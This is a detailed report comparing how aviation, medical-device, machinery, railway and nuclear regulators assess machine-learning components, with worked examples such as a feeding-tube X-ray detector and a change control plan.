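The two authorities disagree more sharply about what the evidence should consist of. The FAA is concerned that ED-324 concentrates on the development process rather than on the model that ends up in the aircraft. It has listed six characteristics for which developers should write requirements and provide evidence:

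| Characteristic | Question for the landing aid |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do its positions match the correct ones in the data? |
| Behaviour | What does it do inside its operating conditions, and what does it do outside them? |
| Expected error | How large an error should engineers predict in use? |
| Confidence | How good is that calculation, in statistical terms? |
| Sensitivity | How far does the position move if the picture changes slightly? |
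| Data completeness | Do the data cover all valid inputs? |

The FAA has a point, since developers can follow a careful process and still produce a poor network. But tests of the finished model cannot cover the rarest conditions, so most of the evidence available for those conditions is the quality of the data and training. The dispute is partly about emphasis, because learning assurance also includes tests of the converted model, and the FAA's last characteristic concerns the data rather than the model.

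In the meantime, a manufacturer that wants to sell in both the US and the EU may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Both authorities accept DO-178C for conventional software, and Bezzecchi and colleagues hope ED-324 will eventually play the same role for AI. They also want the authorities to accept each other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement and to run joint pilot projects.

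### Pilots and the black box

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to opaque AI in safety-critical roles. According to Halldale, the association calls systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It particularly worries that an AI system may invent an answer outside its operating conditions without telling the crew. It also wants humans to remain the only decision-makers and warns against "granting operational authority, even limited, to AI systems".

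In an EASA survey of aviation professionals, about two-thirds of respondents also expressed reservations about AI, according to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*. The risks they named included performance limits, data protection, liability and security.

EASA replies that its framework already deals with unintended behaviour, uncertain outputs and data from outside the intended conditions. It cites the limits on criticality, the ban on learning in service, continuous monitoring, and explanations that help operators understand a system's limits and intervene safely.

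A landing aid that detects unfamiliar scenes and switches itself off would meet the part of the objection about invented answers, provided that the detection works. But EASA's 2024 concept paper accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "black box" of a network, and lets them manage the remaining risk by other means. Taken literally, the pilots' condition would rule out most deep networks, because engineers can record every calculation in one without being able to say why it produced a given position.

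The two sides disagree about authority. A Level 2 system can select and carry out actions by itself under a pilot's oversight, and the association opposes this limited authority. The question may not be urgent for airline cockpits. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B until 2050.

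## What must be shown for AI in a medical device?

Makers of medical devices, like aircraft manufacturers, usually need approval before selling a new product. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a device in advance, so a company can retrain a neural network and release the new version without applying again. This approach builds on older standards for risk and software, which cover devices with and without AI.

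One hypothetical device in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) is software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes. Hospitals feed some patients through a tube into the stomach. If the tube ends up in a lung, feeding can kill the patient, so staff check its position with a chest X-ray. The software flags X-rays that probably show a misplaced tube, and the radiologist reads those first.

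### The standards for risk and software

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, shares IEC 61508's definition of risk and its three steps for reducing risk, from safer design to warnings. The manufacturer identifies hazards, works out how each could hurt someone, and estimates and reduces the risks. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. If a risk still exceeds them and cannot practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer may accept it only if the medical benefits outweigh it. After the device goes on sale, the manufacturer must collect information from its use and revisit the analysis.

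Manufacturers often split the probability of harm into two factors:

probability of harm = *P*₁ × *P*₂

where *P*₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises and *P*₂ the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose that 3 per cent of X-rays show a misplaced tube and the detector misses 10 per cent of those, so *P*₁ is 0.003. In 2 per cent of the missed cases, staff start feeding before a radiologist has seen the X-ray, and the patient suffers serious harm. The risk is then 6 in 100,000 X-rays. If retraining cuts the misses to 7 per cent, the risk falls to 4.2 in 100,000. But if staff come to treat an unflagged X-ray as safe and *P*₂ rises to 3 per cent, the risk is 6.3 in 100,000, slightly worse than with the old detector. (These figures are invented.)

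The American standards body AAMI and its British counterpart BSI publish guidance, known as 34971, on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. It keeps ISO 14971's process and adds typical hazards, such as biased data, too much trust in the output, and models that change in use. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, refers manufacturers to 34971 and lists its own risks, including tiredness from constantly checking the AI's work, alert fatigue, and the gradual loss of clinical knowledge. The draft warns that such problems may develop over time and not show up in tests, so a manufacturer can't measure *P*₂ reliably before launch.

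IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle. It sorts software into three safety classes by the harm it could cause despite safeguards outside the software.

| Class | Possible harm | Main development work |
|---|---|---|
| A | None, or no unacceptable risk | Planning, requirements, system testing, change control and fixing problems |
| B | Non-serious injury | The same, plus an architecture, checks on each unit and integration tests |
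| C | Death or serious injury | The same, plus a detailed design for each unit |

To assign the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail. The tube detector would be in Class C unless a safeguard outside the software was good enough, such as a hospital rule that nobody starts feeding until a radiologist has confirmed the tube's position. But staff may follow that rule less strictly once they trust the software.

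The standard works well for the program that loads the X-rays and sorts the queue. It also requires manufacturers to identify and manage third-party software, which would include the library that runs the network. But it has no requirements for training data, and a detailed design for each software unit means little for a network's millions of learned parameters.

### Good machine learning practice

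In 2021, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, tried to fill this gap by publishing ten principles. *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025) describes the 2025 international version as practically identical. The table paraphrases the principles in IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) and applies them to the tube detector.

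| Principle | What it could mean for the tube detector |
|---|---|
| Understand the intended use and involve several kinds of expert | Nurses who place the tubes help to define the software's task |
| Follow good software engineering, design and security practice | Engineers can reproduce any version they have released |
| Evaluate the device on data that represent the intended patients | The data cover the ages and illnesses that hospitals will see |
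| Keep training and test data independent | No patient appears in both sets |
| Choose a suitable reference standard | Several radiologists agree on the tube's true position |
| Suit the model to the data and the intended use | Engineers choose a simpler network if they have few X-rays of misplaced tubes |
| Assess the human and the AI as a team | A trial measures how soon radiologists find misplaced tubes with and without the software |
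| Test under clinically relevant conditions | The tests include blurred X-rays and patients with other tubes and wires |
| Give users clear, essential information | The instructions state how many misplaced tubes the software misses |
| Monitor the device in use and manage the risks of retraining | The company compares the flags with radiologists' reports |

The principles contain no numerical limits, and IMDRF presents them partly as a call to standards bodies to develop the details. An assessor can still check some of them directly. One principle is that test data should be independent of training data. If X-rays of one patient appear in both, the network may do well on the test by recognising that patient's anatomy. Shared patients are easy to look for, but the principle also covers dependence through hospitals and how they acquire data, which is harder to rule out.

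The three regulators added principles on transparency in 2024, in MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024).

### The FDA's life-cycle guidance

The FDA turned many of these ideas into advice on what to submit for approval. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, has appendices on usability testing and an example model card, a short summary of a model for users. *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, lists the main topics as the device and its labelling, risk assessment, data management, model development, validation, performance monitoring and cybersecurity.

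Machine learning engineers often use "validation" to mean choosing between trained models, while the FDA reserves the word for showing that the device meets users' needs. A company that reported its engineers' "validation accuracy" as proof of performance would be reporting results on data used to choose the model.

Under the draft, a company should explain how it collected and labelled its training and test data, how it established the correct answers and whether the data represent the patients. It should describe cleaning only for the training data, because companies should not clean test data, according to Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*. If the maker of the tube detector removed blurred X-rays from the test set, the detector would perform better in the test than in a busy intensive care unit.

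The guidance is still a draft. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed finalising it as a second-tier priority. On 1 October 2026 the agency moved it to the top tier for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The final version may have a different title, because the agency is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents, according to RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as ‘super intelligence’ going forward*.

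Another top priority is a draft on generative AI. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on the subject in August. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper rates risk by how independently the device acts and by how severe the harm would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

### A change control plan for the tube detector

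Normally, a manufacturer needs new FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining often counts as such a change. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, it can make the planned changes without a new submission. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the FDA reissued its guidance on these plans in August 2025 with the same three parts.

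#### Description of modifications

The company lists a small number of specific changes that it can test. For each one, it says how often it expects to make the change, whether software or people will carry it out, and whether every hospital will get the same version. A plan for the tube detector might have two:

1. Retrain the network on new X-rays, at most twice a year, so that it finds more misplaced tubes.
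2. Support more models of X-ray machine that meet a minimum image quality.

Engineers would make both changes themselves and send the same version to every hospital. The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself, but it suggests setting clear limits on those updates.

#### Modification protocol

The protocol explains how the company will make and test each change. It has four parts: data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. For the first change, it might require that three radiologists independently determine each tube's position and that the test X-rays come from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. Retraining would start after the company had collected 20,000 new X-rays, or earlier if monitoring showed data drift.

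The company must also set the acceptance limits in advance. The FDA's example uses letters in place of percentages, so the figures here are invented. Sensitivity is the share of misplaced tubes that the software flags, and specificity is the share of correctly placed tubes that it does not flag.

| Measure | Original version | Limit for a new version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | Lower confidence limit above 90% | 93% (91.4% to 94.6%) |
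| Specificity | 92% | Lower confidence limit above 90% | 91.5% (90.6% to 92.4%) |
| Sensitivity with bedside X-ray machines | 89% | At least 87% | 88% |

The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated as

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the measured share and *n* the number of X-rays. The test set contains 1,000 misplaced tubes and 4,000 correctly placed ones, and the retrained version passes all three tests. With only 200 misplaced tubes, the same sensitivity of 93 per cent would have a lower limit of 89.5 per cent, and the version would fail.

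The limit for bedside machines is weaker because it does not account for statistical uncertainty. If just 100 of the misplaced tubes came from these machines, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 82 to 94 per cent.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original as well as with the previous one, because small losses could otherwise add up. If each version could lose 2 percentage points of specificity compared with the last, five updates could reduce specificity from 92 to 82 per cent.

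A company could also keep retraining until one version passed by luck. Suppose it tested 20 versions whose true sensitivity was still 90 per cent. Each would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing the sensitivity test. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40 per cent. The protocol should therefore state that if a version fails, the company will record the failure and not release the change, and that it may test again only if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan.

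Finally, the update procedures cover how the company will install the new version, change the instructions, tell hospitals about differences in performance, and monitor the results. They may also include a way to return to the previous version.

#### Impact assessment

Here the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then of all the changes together. In 10,000 X-rays with 300 misplaced tubes, the retrained detector would miss 21 instead of 30 and raise about 825 false alarms instead of 776. Nine more patients would get an early warning, but each extra false alarm would push other X-rays further back in the queue.

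The two planned changes can also affect each other. X-rays from newly supported machines will eventually enter the training data and could make the detector worse on the older machines. The company has to explain how its tests would reveal this.

### Changes outside the plan

A change is consistent with the plan only if the plan describes it and the company follows the agreed method. The examples below adapt several of the FDA's scenarios to the tube detector.

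| Change | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A retrained version meets all the limits | Yes | The company made a planned change in the planned way |
| The software works equally well with a new X-ray machine of the required quality | Yes | The same |
| One radiologist determines the correct answers instead of three | No | The company changed the test method |
| The software also looks for collapsed lungs | No | The plan does not include this function |
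| A hospital wants to use it for a group of patients outside the intended use | No | The plan covers only the intended patients |

Even if the new collapsed-lung function is as accurate as the tube detector, it falls outside the plan because the FDA has never considered what could go wrong when radiologists use it.

If a change isn't in the plan, the company applies the ordinary rules to decide whether it needs a new submission. It will probably need one if it makes a planned change by a method other than the one in the plan. The guidance isn't binding, but deviating from an authorised plan can make the device illegal to sell. The FDA can then have the device seized or ask a court for an injunction.

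### How this differs from freezing the model

The tube detector in this example stays fixed between releases, and its engineers retrain it offline, as EASA requires for aircraft. The two regulators differ in when they decide on an update. EASA treats an update as a controlled change to an approved product, while the FDA can approve the method and limits of an update before the new network exists.

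The main argument for the FDA approving changes in advance is that a frozen model can become less safe when hospitals buy new machines or treat different patients. If every update requires a new submission, a company may put off improvements. The drawback is that nobody outside the company has to check the test results before release. The company must keep records, but if it has labelled the test data badly, the FDA may find out only after patients have been harmed. Advance approval is therefore easiest to justify for changes that can be tested reliably and reversed quickly.

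### Clinical safety in the NHS

England's National Health Service (NHS) has its own standards for health software, alongside medical device law. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. According to *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025), the standards require a hazard log, which records hazards, controls and evidence, and a clinical safety case showing that the remaining risks are acceptable. They also require monitoring and incident management after the software goes into use.

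Involving the hospital makes sense because the risk depends partly on how the hospital works. The same tube detector is more dangerous in a hospital where X-rays wait until morning than in one where a radiologist is always on duty. The manufacturer can measure how often the software misses a tube, but only the hospital knows what its staff do after a miss.

Gigiu, an independent researcher and nurse, argues that the standards lack guidance on providing evidence about a model's reasoning or data drift. Gigiu's 2025 proposal would add explanations of the AI's behaviour to the existing documents for hazard identification, verification, clinical evaluation, the safety case and post-release monitoring. For the tube detector, a map of the image areas that most influenced the output might show that the network was reacting to a label that one hospital puts on its urgent X-rays. Engineers could record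 this as a hazard and retrain the network.

The proposal is not NHS policy, and its worked example uses a simulated warning system for sepsis, so there is no evidence yet that the proposal makes patients safer. It also treats AI in general as non-deterministic, which is true of many generative systems but not of most image classifiers. Its point about data drift is stronger, because a safety case written at launch needs new evidence as patients and equipment change.

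### Medical device law and the AI Act

In the EU, the tube detector would come under Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, so both the Act and the Medical Device Regulation would apply. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is in Class IIa or higher, and a notified body must assess it. That requirement also makes most diagnostic AI high-risk under the AI Act.

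The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the medical device procedure, so the manufacturer does not need a separate assessment and can put the evidence for both laws in one technical file. The manufacturer can start from its ISO 14971 risk analysis, but it must also consider risks to fundamental rights, show that its data are suitable and make the system keep logs. The Commission has cited the European edition of ISO 14971 for medical device law but not for the AI Act, so following it gives a presumption of conformity only with medical device law.

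Under the AI Act, a change such as retraining does not count as a "substantial modification" if the provider planned and documented it at the first assessment, which resembles the FDA's approach. But under EU medical device law, the notified body generally has to approve changes that could affect a certified device's safety or performance. A company that can release a retrained tube detector in the US under its plan may therefore have to wait for approval in Europe.

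## What applies to AI in machinery, railways and nuclear plants?

Machine builders, railways and nuclear operators followed detailed safety standards long before machine learning was ready for industrial use, and the rules for using it now differ between the three sectors. EU machinery law allows machine learning in safety functions, subject to outside assessment. The European railway software standard restricts its use. The UK's nuclear regulator has no specific rule on machine learning and expects the operator to argue that a particular use is safe.

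### Machinery: robots and "self-evolving" safety functions

Machine designers start with ISO 12100, which covers risk assessment and risk reduction. If a control system has to reduce a risk, ISO 13849-1 grades it by performance level (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest). PL d allows 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the same band as SIL 2. ISO 13849-1 also sorts hardware designs into categories. In category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function.

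ISO 10218, revised in 2025, applies these grades to industrial robots. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the old edition required PL d and category 3 for every function, while the new one suggests a default level for each. The default is PL c for an emergency stop and PL d for a protective stop, which halts the robot when a sensor detects a person. Designers can choose another level after a more thorough risk assessment, and robots too weak to pose a significant hazard usually need only PL b.

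If a factory replaces the fence around a robot with a camera and a neural network that triggers the protective stop, the hardware can reach PL d in the usual way, for example with two independent channels. The network is harder to justify, because showing by testing alone that it fails dangerously less than once in a million hours would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years of continuous running in one cell. IBF Solutions lists cybersecurity among the changes to ISO 10218 but does not mention machine learning.

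The technical report ISO/TR 22100-5 explains how to apply ISO 12100 to machine learning. It can help when a neural network creates a hazard, for example in a driverless factory vehicle that operates without barriers (CEN, 2022). BSI's *Safety of machinery* notes that the report does not address safety systems with AI, such as safety-related sensors, so it doesn't help with a camera that is supposed to stop a robot. A new edition of ISO 12100 will mention the self-evolving behaviour of AI in its chapter on risk assessment, according to the draft foreword reproduced by Certifico. The public could comment on the draft until 14 September 2026 (DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026)).

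#### The new Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Part A of the Regulation's Annex I lists products that a notified body must always assess. These include safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and similar systems built into a machine.

The Regulation also requires self-evolving control systems to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and to record data on safety-related decisions. The manufacturer must be able to produce this data for a year. Someone must also be able to correct the machine at any time. For any control system, the manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment, and the machine may not change its own settings in a way that could be dangerous. The camera could therefore learn to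 recognise a new type of overalls while in use only if this could not make it miss people. That is so hard to prove that most manufacturers will freeze the network before sale.

But the Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that is frozen after training. Intertek (2025), a certification company, points out that most machine learning systems adapt their parameters only during training. A narrow reading, covering only systems that keep learning in use, fits the Regulation's general principles, which refer to hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after it goes on the market. However, hardly anyone would risk selling a safety function that keeps learning, so under this reading the two entries in Part A would cover almost nothing.

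The answer may make little difference for a camera sold as a separate safety device. Part B of Annex I already lists devices that detect people. According to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), manufacturers may assess Part B products themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. No such standard yet covers a trained network, so the camera would need assessment by a notified body anyway.

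The reading matters more if a robot maker builds the same frozen network into its own robot. Industrial robots are not in Part B, so on the narrow reading the maker could assess the whole robot without a third party. The AI would then probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class, which depends on third-party assessment. If so, the AI requirements that the EU must add to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028 would not apply to it either.

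Four industry associations asked the Commission to delay the two AI entries until at least 24 months after official guidance had settled their meaning. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that outside assessment is crucial for such machines and that a delay would add uncertainty. By March 2026 the associations had dropped the request without giving a reason, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The guidance is still incomplete. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that four chapters came out in October, but the editors had not yet agreed on the chapter on AI safety functions.

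#### Who assesses the machine

Europe's notified bodies for machinery have agreed that if a machine has a built-in self-evolving system, they will assess only that system (European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)*, 2026). The manufacturer remains responsible for checking the complete machine. A notified body could therefore approve a camera-based detector, and the manufacturer could still mount the camera where a stack of pallets blocks its view.

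The notified bodies also agree that a machinery body can check the AI Act's technical requirements without being a full notified body under that Act. They took this rule from Article 43(3). That article stopped covering machinery when the 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B, so they may have to revise the sheet.

The Commission cited the robot standards on 7 September 2026, but under the old Directive. New robots will lose the resulting presumption of conformity in January unless the Commission cites the standards again under the Regulation. In April the Commission told the Machinery Expert Group that its first citations under the Regulation were a priority.

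A manufacturer that wants to use AI now can use the same arrangement as for the guarded pedestrian detector. A conventional laser scanner performs the safety function, and the camera only slows the robot earlier.

### Railways: a restriction that stays in place

European railway engineers use three linked standards. EN 50126 sets out a life cycle for managing reliability, availability, maintainability and safety. EN 50129 covers safety-related electronic systems for signalling and requires a safety case. EN 50716 covers software on trains and in signalling, and replaced the separate standards for each in 2023.

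Like IEC 61508, EN 50716 rates development techniques for each SIL. It also has a grade below SIL 1, called Basic Integrity. Row 13 of its Table A.3 is called "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". Braband and Schäbe based their narrow reading of IEC 61508 on the words "fault correction", which this row does not contain, so their reading does not apply to the railway standard.

The row contains no recommendation for or against AI at Basic Integrity. In its explanation of the 2026 amendment, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, the committee says it is too early for "less restrictive provisions", which confirms that the standard restricts AI in safety functions.

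#### The 2026 draft amendment

CENELEC sent the draft amendment to its national members in April 2026, with comments due by 26 June. It introduces no new technical requirements and leaves the ratings as they are. The main changes are clarifications:

- Table A.3 is for designing the architecture of software that runs on the railway. It does not directly apply to support tools or to the production of source code and application data.
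- AI can be part of any class of development tool, including tools whose output ends up in the running software.
- Developers who use cloud-based tools should record the versions of the models and data, and consider keeping local copies in case the supplier changes or withdraws the tool.
- A rewritten annex explains how developers might use AI and what difficulties to expect.

The first two clarifications could matter a great deal to a signalling company that had assumed row 13 also restricted language models that write code. Under the amendment, the rules for tools would apply instead, and the company would have to show that the code was correct or that its checks would catch the errors. A tool can also help to produce software for a SIL 4 function, so iTeh Standards is too narrow in describing the amendment as allowing AI in "non-safety-critical" software.

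#### Four hard problems

The draft is much more cautious about AI that runs on the railway. It says machine learning is useful where engineers cannot fully specify a function with truth tables and Boolean logic. Much of railway signalling can be specified that way. For example, a signal may show green only if the points are locked and the track ahead is clear. Twenty such yes-or-no conditions give only about a million combinations, and a computer can check them all.

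A camera that looks for obstacles in front of a driverless train cannot be specified in this way. It would face all four problems that the draft calls "hard":

1. **Training data.** The data must make it sufficiently unlikely that the train will meet a situation they do not represent, such as a mattress on the track.
2. **Verification.** Engineers cannot analyse the structure of the trained network, so they do not know how much of its behaviour their tests have covered.
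3. **Validation.** They must show that the network has learned the right function. It might have learned to recognise disturbed gravel instead of the obstacles that usually come with it.
4. **Adversarial attacks and missing causality.** Small changes to the input can alter the result, and the network relies on correlations.

The railway committee uses "hard" to mean that nobody can yet be confident of solving these problems with techniques that exist or are under development. This is more pessimistic than ISO/IEC TR 5469, which puts a car's camera network in Class II. The committee's description sounds more like Class III, although the networks are similar, so the two documents differ on how much the available methods can achieve.

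The draft would require developers who use machine learning in a function with a SIL to write the training algorithm and the model's program code according to the standard's normal requirements. They would also have to add measures for the training process and the trained network, but the draft does not specify enough of these measures for a developer to reach a given SIL.

For now, a railway company can use AI at Basic Integrity, in development tools, or in functions that a conventional system protects. If it wants to use AI in a function with a safety integrity level (SIL), its safety case has to justify the departure from the software standard. An independent assessor then reviews the case, and the responsible authority decides whether to allow the system into service.

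### Nuclear plants: the operator argues its own case

The base standard for nuclear control systems is IEC 61513. Engineers use IEC 61226 to sort functions into categories, with A for those most important to safety. IEC 60880 covers software for Category A, and IEC 62138 covers software for Categories B and C. None of these four standards was written with machine learning in mind.

Britain regulates its nuclear plants mainly by goals. The operator must reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable and explain in a safety case how it has done so. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses the safety case. Standards are a good source of evidence, but an operator can use another method if it can show that the result is safe enough. Under prescriptive regulation, the authority sets the method and the operator shows that it has followed it. US nuclear rules are more prescriptive in this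 respect, since they make an edition of IEEE 603, a standard for reactor safety systems, legally binding.

#### The two legs of a British software case

ONR expects the justification for a computer-based system to have two "legs". The first, production excellence, means showing good practice at every stage from specification to commissioning. The second, independent confidence building, means having others examine the finished system thoroughly. Adelard's study for ONR finds that AI weakens both legs.

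The first leg depends on agreed good practice, which hardly exists for AI and may soon be out of date. Even a careful process would offer less protection than usual, because without traceability each stage of development reveals fewer of the faults made in the stage before. The second leg is weaker because independent assessors can often do little more with a trained model than test it from the outside. They may be able to prove that the program running the network will not crash, but this does not show that the network's answers are right.

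Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently be shown to be as reliable as conventional software, except in the simplest applications. The study does not rule out AI altogether, because AI may remove more risk than it adds. It recommends that operators analyse the whole system, including the people who supervise the AI, and it sorts the characteristics that affect assurance into two groups:

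| Level | Characteristics | Easier to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Autonomy, changes over time, tolerance of failure, supervision by people or machines, staff competence | A tool that suggests which pump to inspect, with an engineer checking each suggestion |
| AI component | Type of learning, training process, requirements, data, testing, control of updates | A network that stays fixed after training and has a narrow task |

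A human supervisor helps only if they can recognise an error and have time to act. Otherwise, Adelard warns, the supervisor may be mainly a "liability sink" who takes the blame for mistakes they could not have caught. Adelard also considers it infeasible in most cases to assure a system that keeps learning, because the operator would have to show that every possible change was safe.

#### The British, American and Canadian principles

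In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the UK (ONR) and the US (NRC) published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The principles are not requirements or formal guidance, and approval by one regulator does not bind the others. The paper divides uses of AI into four regions.

| | A person decides, with help from the AI | The AI acts with little or no human intervention |
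|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Region 1: the most flexibility | Region 2: less time to correct mistakes |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Region 3: people must check the output thoroughly before using it | Region 4: the AI must work, or a more robust system must contain its failures |

Region 3 might include a tool that helps design a safety system, and Region 4 might include an AI algorithm that controls or protects the reactor. An AI system can also affect safety more than its region suggests. The regulators describe one that analyses maintenance data and recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. If the turbine then has more unexpected shutdowns, the reactor protection system has to act more often.

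Suppose that such shutdowns increase from one a year to two, and that the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. The expected frequency of an unprotected shutdown doubles, from once in 10,000 years to once in 5,000, although the AI has no connection to the protection system. (These figures are invented.)

The regulators know of no way to calculate the probability that an AI component will fail, so they want reliability to come from other parts of the design, such as conventional limits on the AI's outputs or an independent backup. They also prefer the simplest technology that can do the job, which will often mean not using AI.

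The regulators suggest that an operator that wants an AI aid in a reactor control room start with a gap analysis. The operator finds the existing standards on control rooms, software and the classification of functions, identifies where AI makes them inapplicable, and finds a way to manage the risk in each gap. Operators can do this today, and it may be the only practical route for some time, because the regulators did not expect AI-specific nuclear standards in the near future.

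### Rules or goals

All three sectors combine prescriptive and goal-based requirements. EU machinery law, for example, sets goals but also prescribes who must assess certain products.

| | Machinery in the EU | Railways in Europe | Nuclear plants in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of regulation | Goals in law, with detailed standards to help meet them | Mostly prescriptive for software, with a safety case for the system | Mainly goal-based |
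| AI in the highest-integrity functions | Allowed if it meets the law's requirements, but no harmonised standard shows how | Restricted by the software standard | No specific ban, but very hard to justify |
| Who assesses | A notified body for self-evolving safety functions | An independent assessor, then the responsible authority | ONR, on the basis of the operator's case |

Prescriptive rules specify what engineers must do and make it easier for different assessors to reach the same decision, but they take a long time to change. The railway committee's restriction will stay in place until a later revision, even if someone solves one of the four hard problems next year. Under a goal-based system, the regulator can accept new evidence as soon as it exists, but both the operator and the regulator need enough expertise to judge it. The operator also has an interest in presenting its case favourably.

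Goal-based regulation does not necessarily make AI easier to approve. A British operator that wanted a neural network to shut down a reactor would face much the same problems of specification and testing as a signalling company. The difference is clearer where AI also reduces a risk. The three nuclear regulators give the example of a robot that replaces people working at a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material. The robot might damage the box, but the workers would receive less radiation. In a goal-based case the operator can weigh the risk of damage against the reduced exposure, whereas a table of software techniques does not account for that benefit.

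## What explanations do the standards require?

Railway and nuclear specialists are wary of neural networks partly because engineers often cannot explain why a network produced a particular output. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) develop methods for finding the reasons. Several standards and laws now call for explanations, but they differ on who should receive them, and most of these documents are advisory.

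Explainability is the ability to give a person the reasons for an AI system's output in a form that person can use. Transparency is broader and covers information about a system's purpose, data, limits and operation. If the manual for an aircraft's landing aid lists how often the aid gets the runway's position wrong, the aid is more transparent, but pilots still don't know why it calculated a particular position.

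*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four other definitions from recent research and concludes that none applies universally. For safety, it is more useful to distinguish a "rationale" from a "justification", as ISO/IEC (2025) did in a March draft of TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability that it published that September. A rationale identifies what actually affected a decision, while a justification gives reasons that would be enough to make that decision, whether or not they played any part.

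Suppose the landing aid suggests breaking off an approach and displays "25 metres left of the centre line". If the aircraft is that far off, this is a good justification, and the pilots can check it through the windscreen. But the network may still have reacted to a lorry parked beside the runway. The pilots don't need to know that, but an engineer who wants to correct the network needs the rationale.

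| Who needs it | Typical question | Main provisions | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What has the network learned to recognise? | ISO/IEC TS 6254; ISO/PAS 8800, Annex D; EASA's development explainability | Advisory |
| Assessor | Can I check the developer's claims? | IEEE 7001; EASA's development explainability | Advisory |
| Operator | Should I rely on this output? | EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Binding, from December 2027 at the earliest |
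| | | EASA's operational explainability; the 2024 transparency principles for medical devices; IEEE 7001 | Advisory |
| Affected person | What part did AI play in this decision about me? | EU AI Act, Article 86 | Binding, but rarely relevant to safety systems |
| | | IEEE 7001; the 2024 principles | Advisory |
| Accident investigator | What happened inside the system before the crash? | EASA's recording objectives; IEEE 7001 | Advisory |

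A company must meet the requirements of IEEE 7001 to claim conformity, but no general law obliges it to make that claim. EASA's objectives can become binding on a single project through a special condition.

### Developers

TS 6254 describes explanation methods and gives guidance on which ones suit which purpose at each stage of the life cycle. Its draft groups them into four technical approaches: studying a model's errors, analysing the model after training, building it from parts that people can understand, and designing it to produce extra information with each output. An annex warns that people reading an explanation may see what they expected to see, or give a persuasive explanation more weight than it deserves.

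Road vehicle standards give explanations a more direct role in safety. According to Fresz and colleagues, ISO 21448 recommends analysing whether a learned model bases its decisions on relevant data, and developers can make the result a pass/fail criterion. Annex D of ISO/PAS 8800 discusses explainability as a safety-related property. Priyadershi and colleagues add that the standard's main text lists two relevant analysis techniques, causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis.

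In aviation, EASA asks developers to identify everyone who needs explanations, apart from the end user, describe what each of them needs, and choose suitable methods. The explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, reveal remaining bias and help to show that there is no unintended behaviour. In conventional software, traceability and structural coverage largely serve these purposes.

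An explanation can cover the whole model (a global explanation) or one output (a local one). If the landing aid has learned to recognise runways partly by the mown grass beside them, a local explanation of its output for one picture might suggest the problem, but engineers would need a global analysis to measure how much the network depends on grass. EASA treats the available methods as illustrative because the research is still developing. It also considers explanations impractical until learning assurance has given confidence in the network's performance.

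### Assessors and the levels of IEEE 7001

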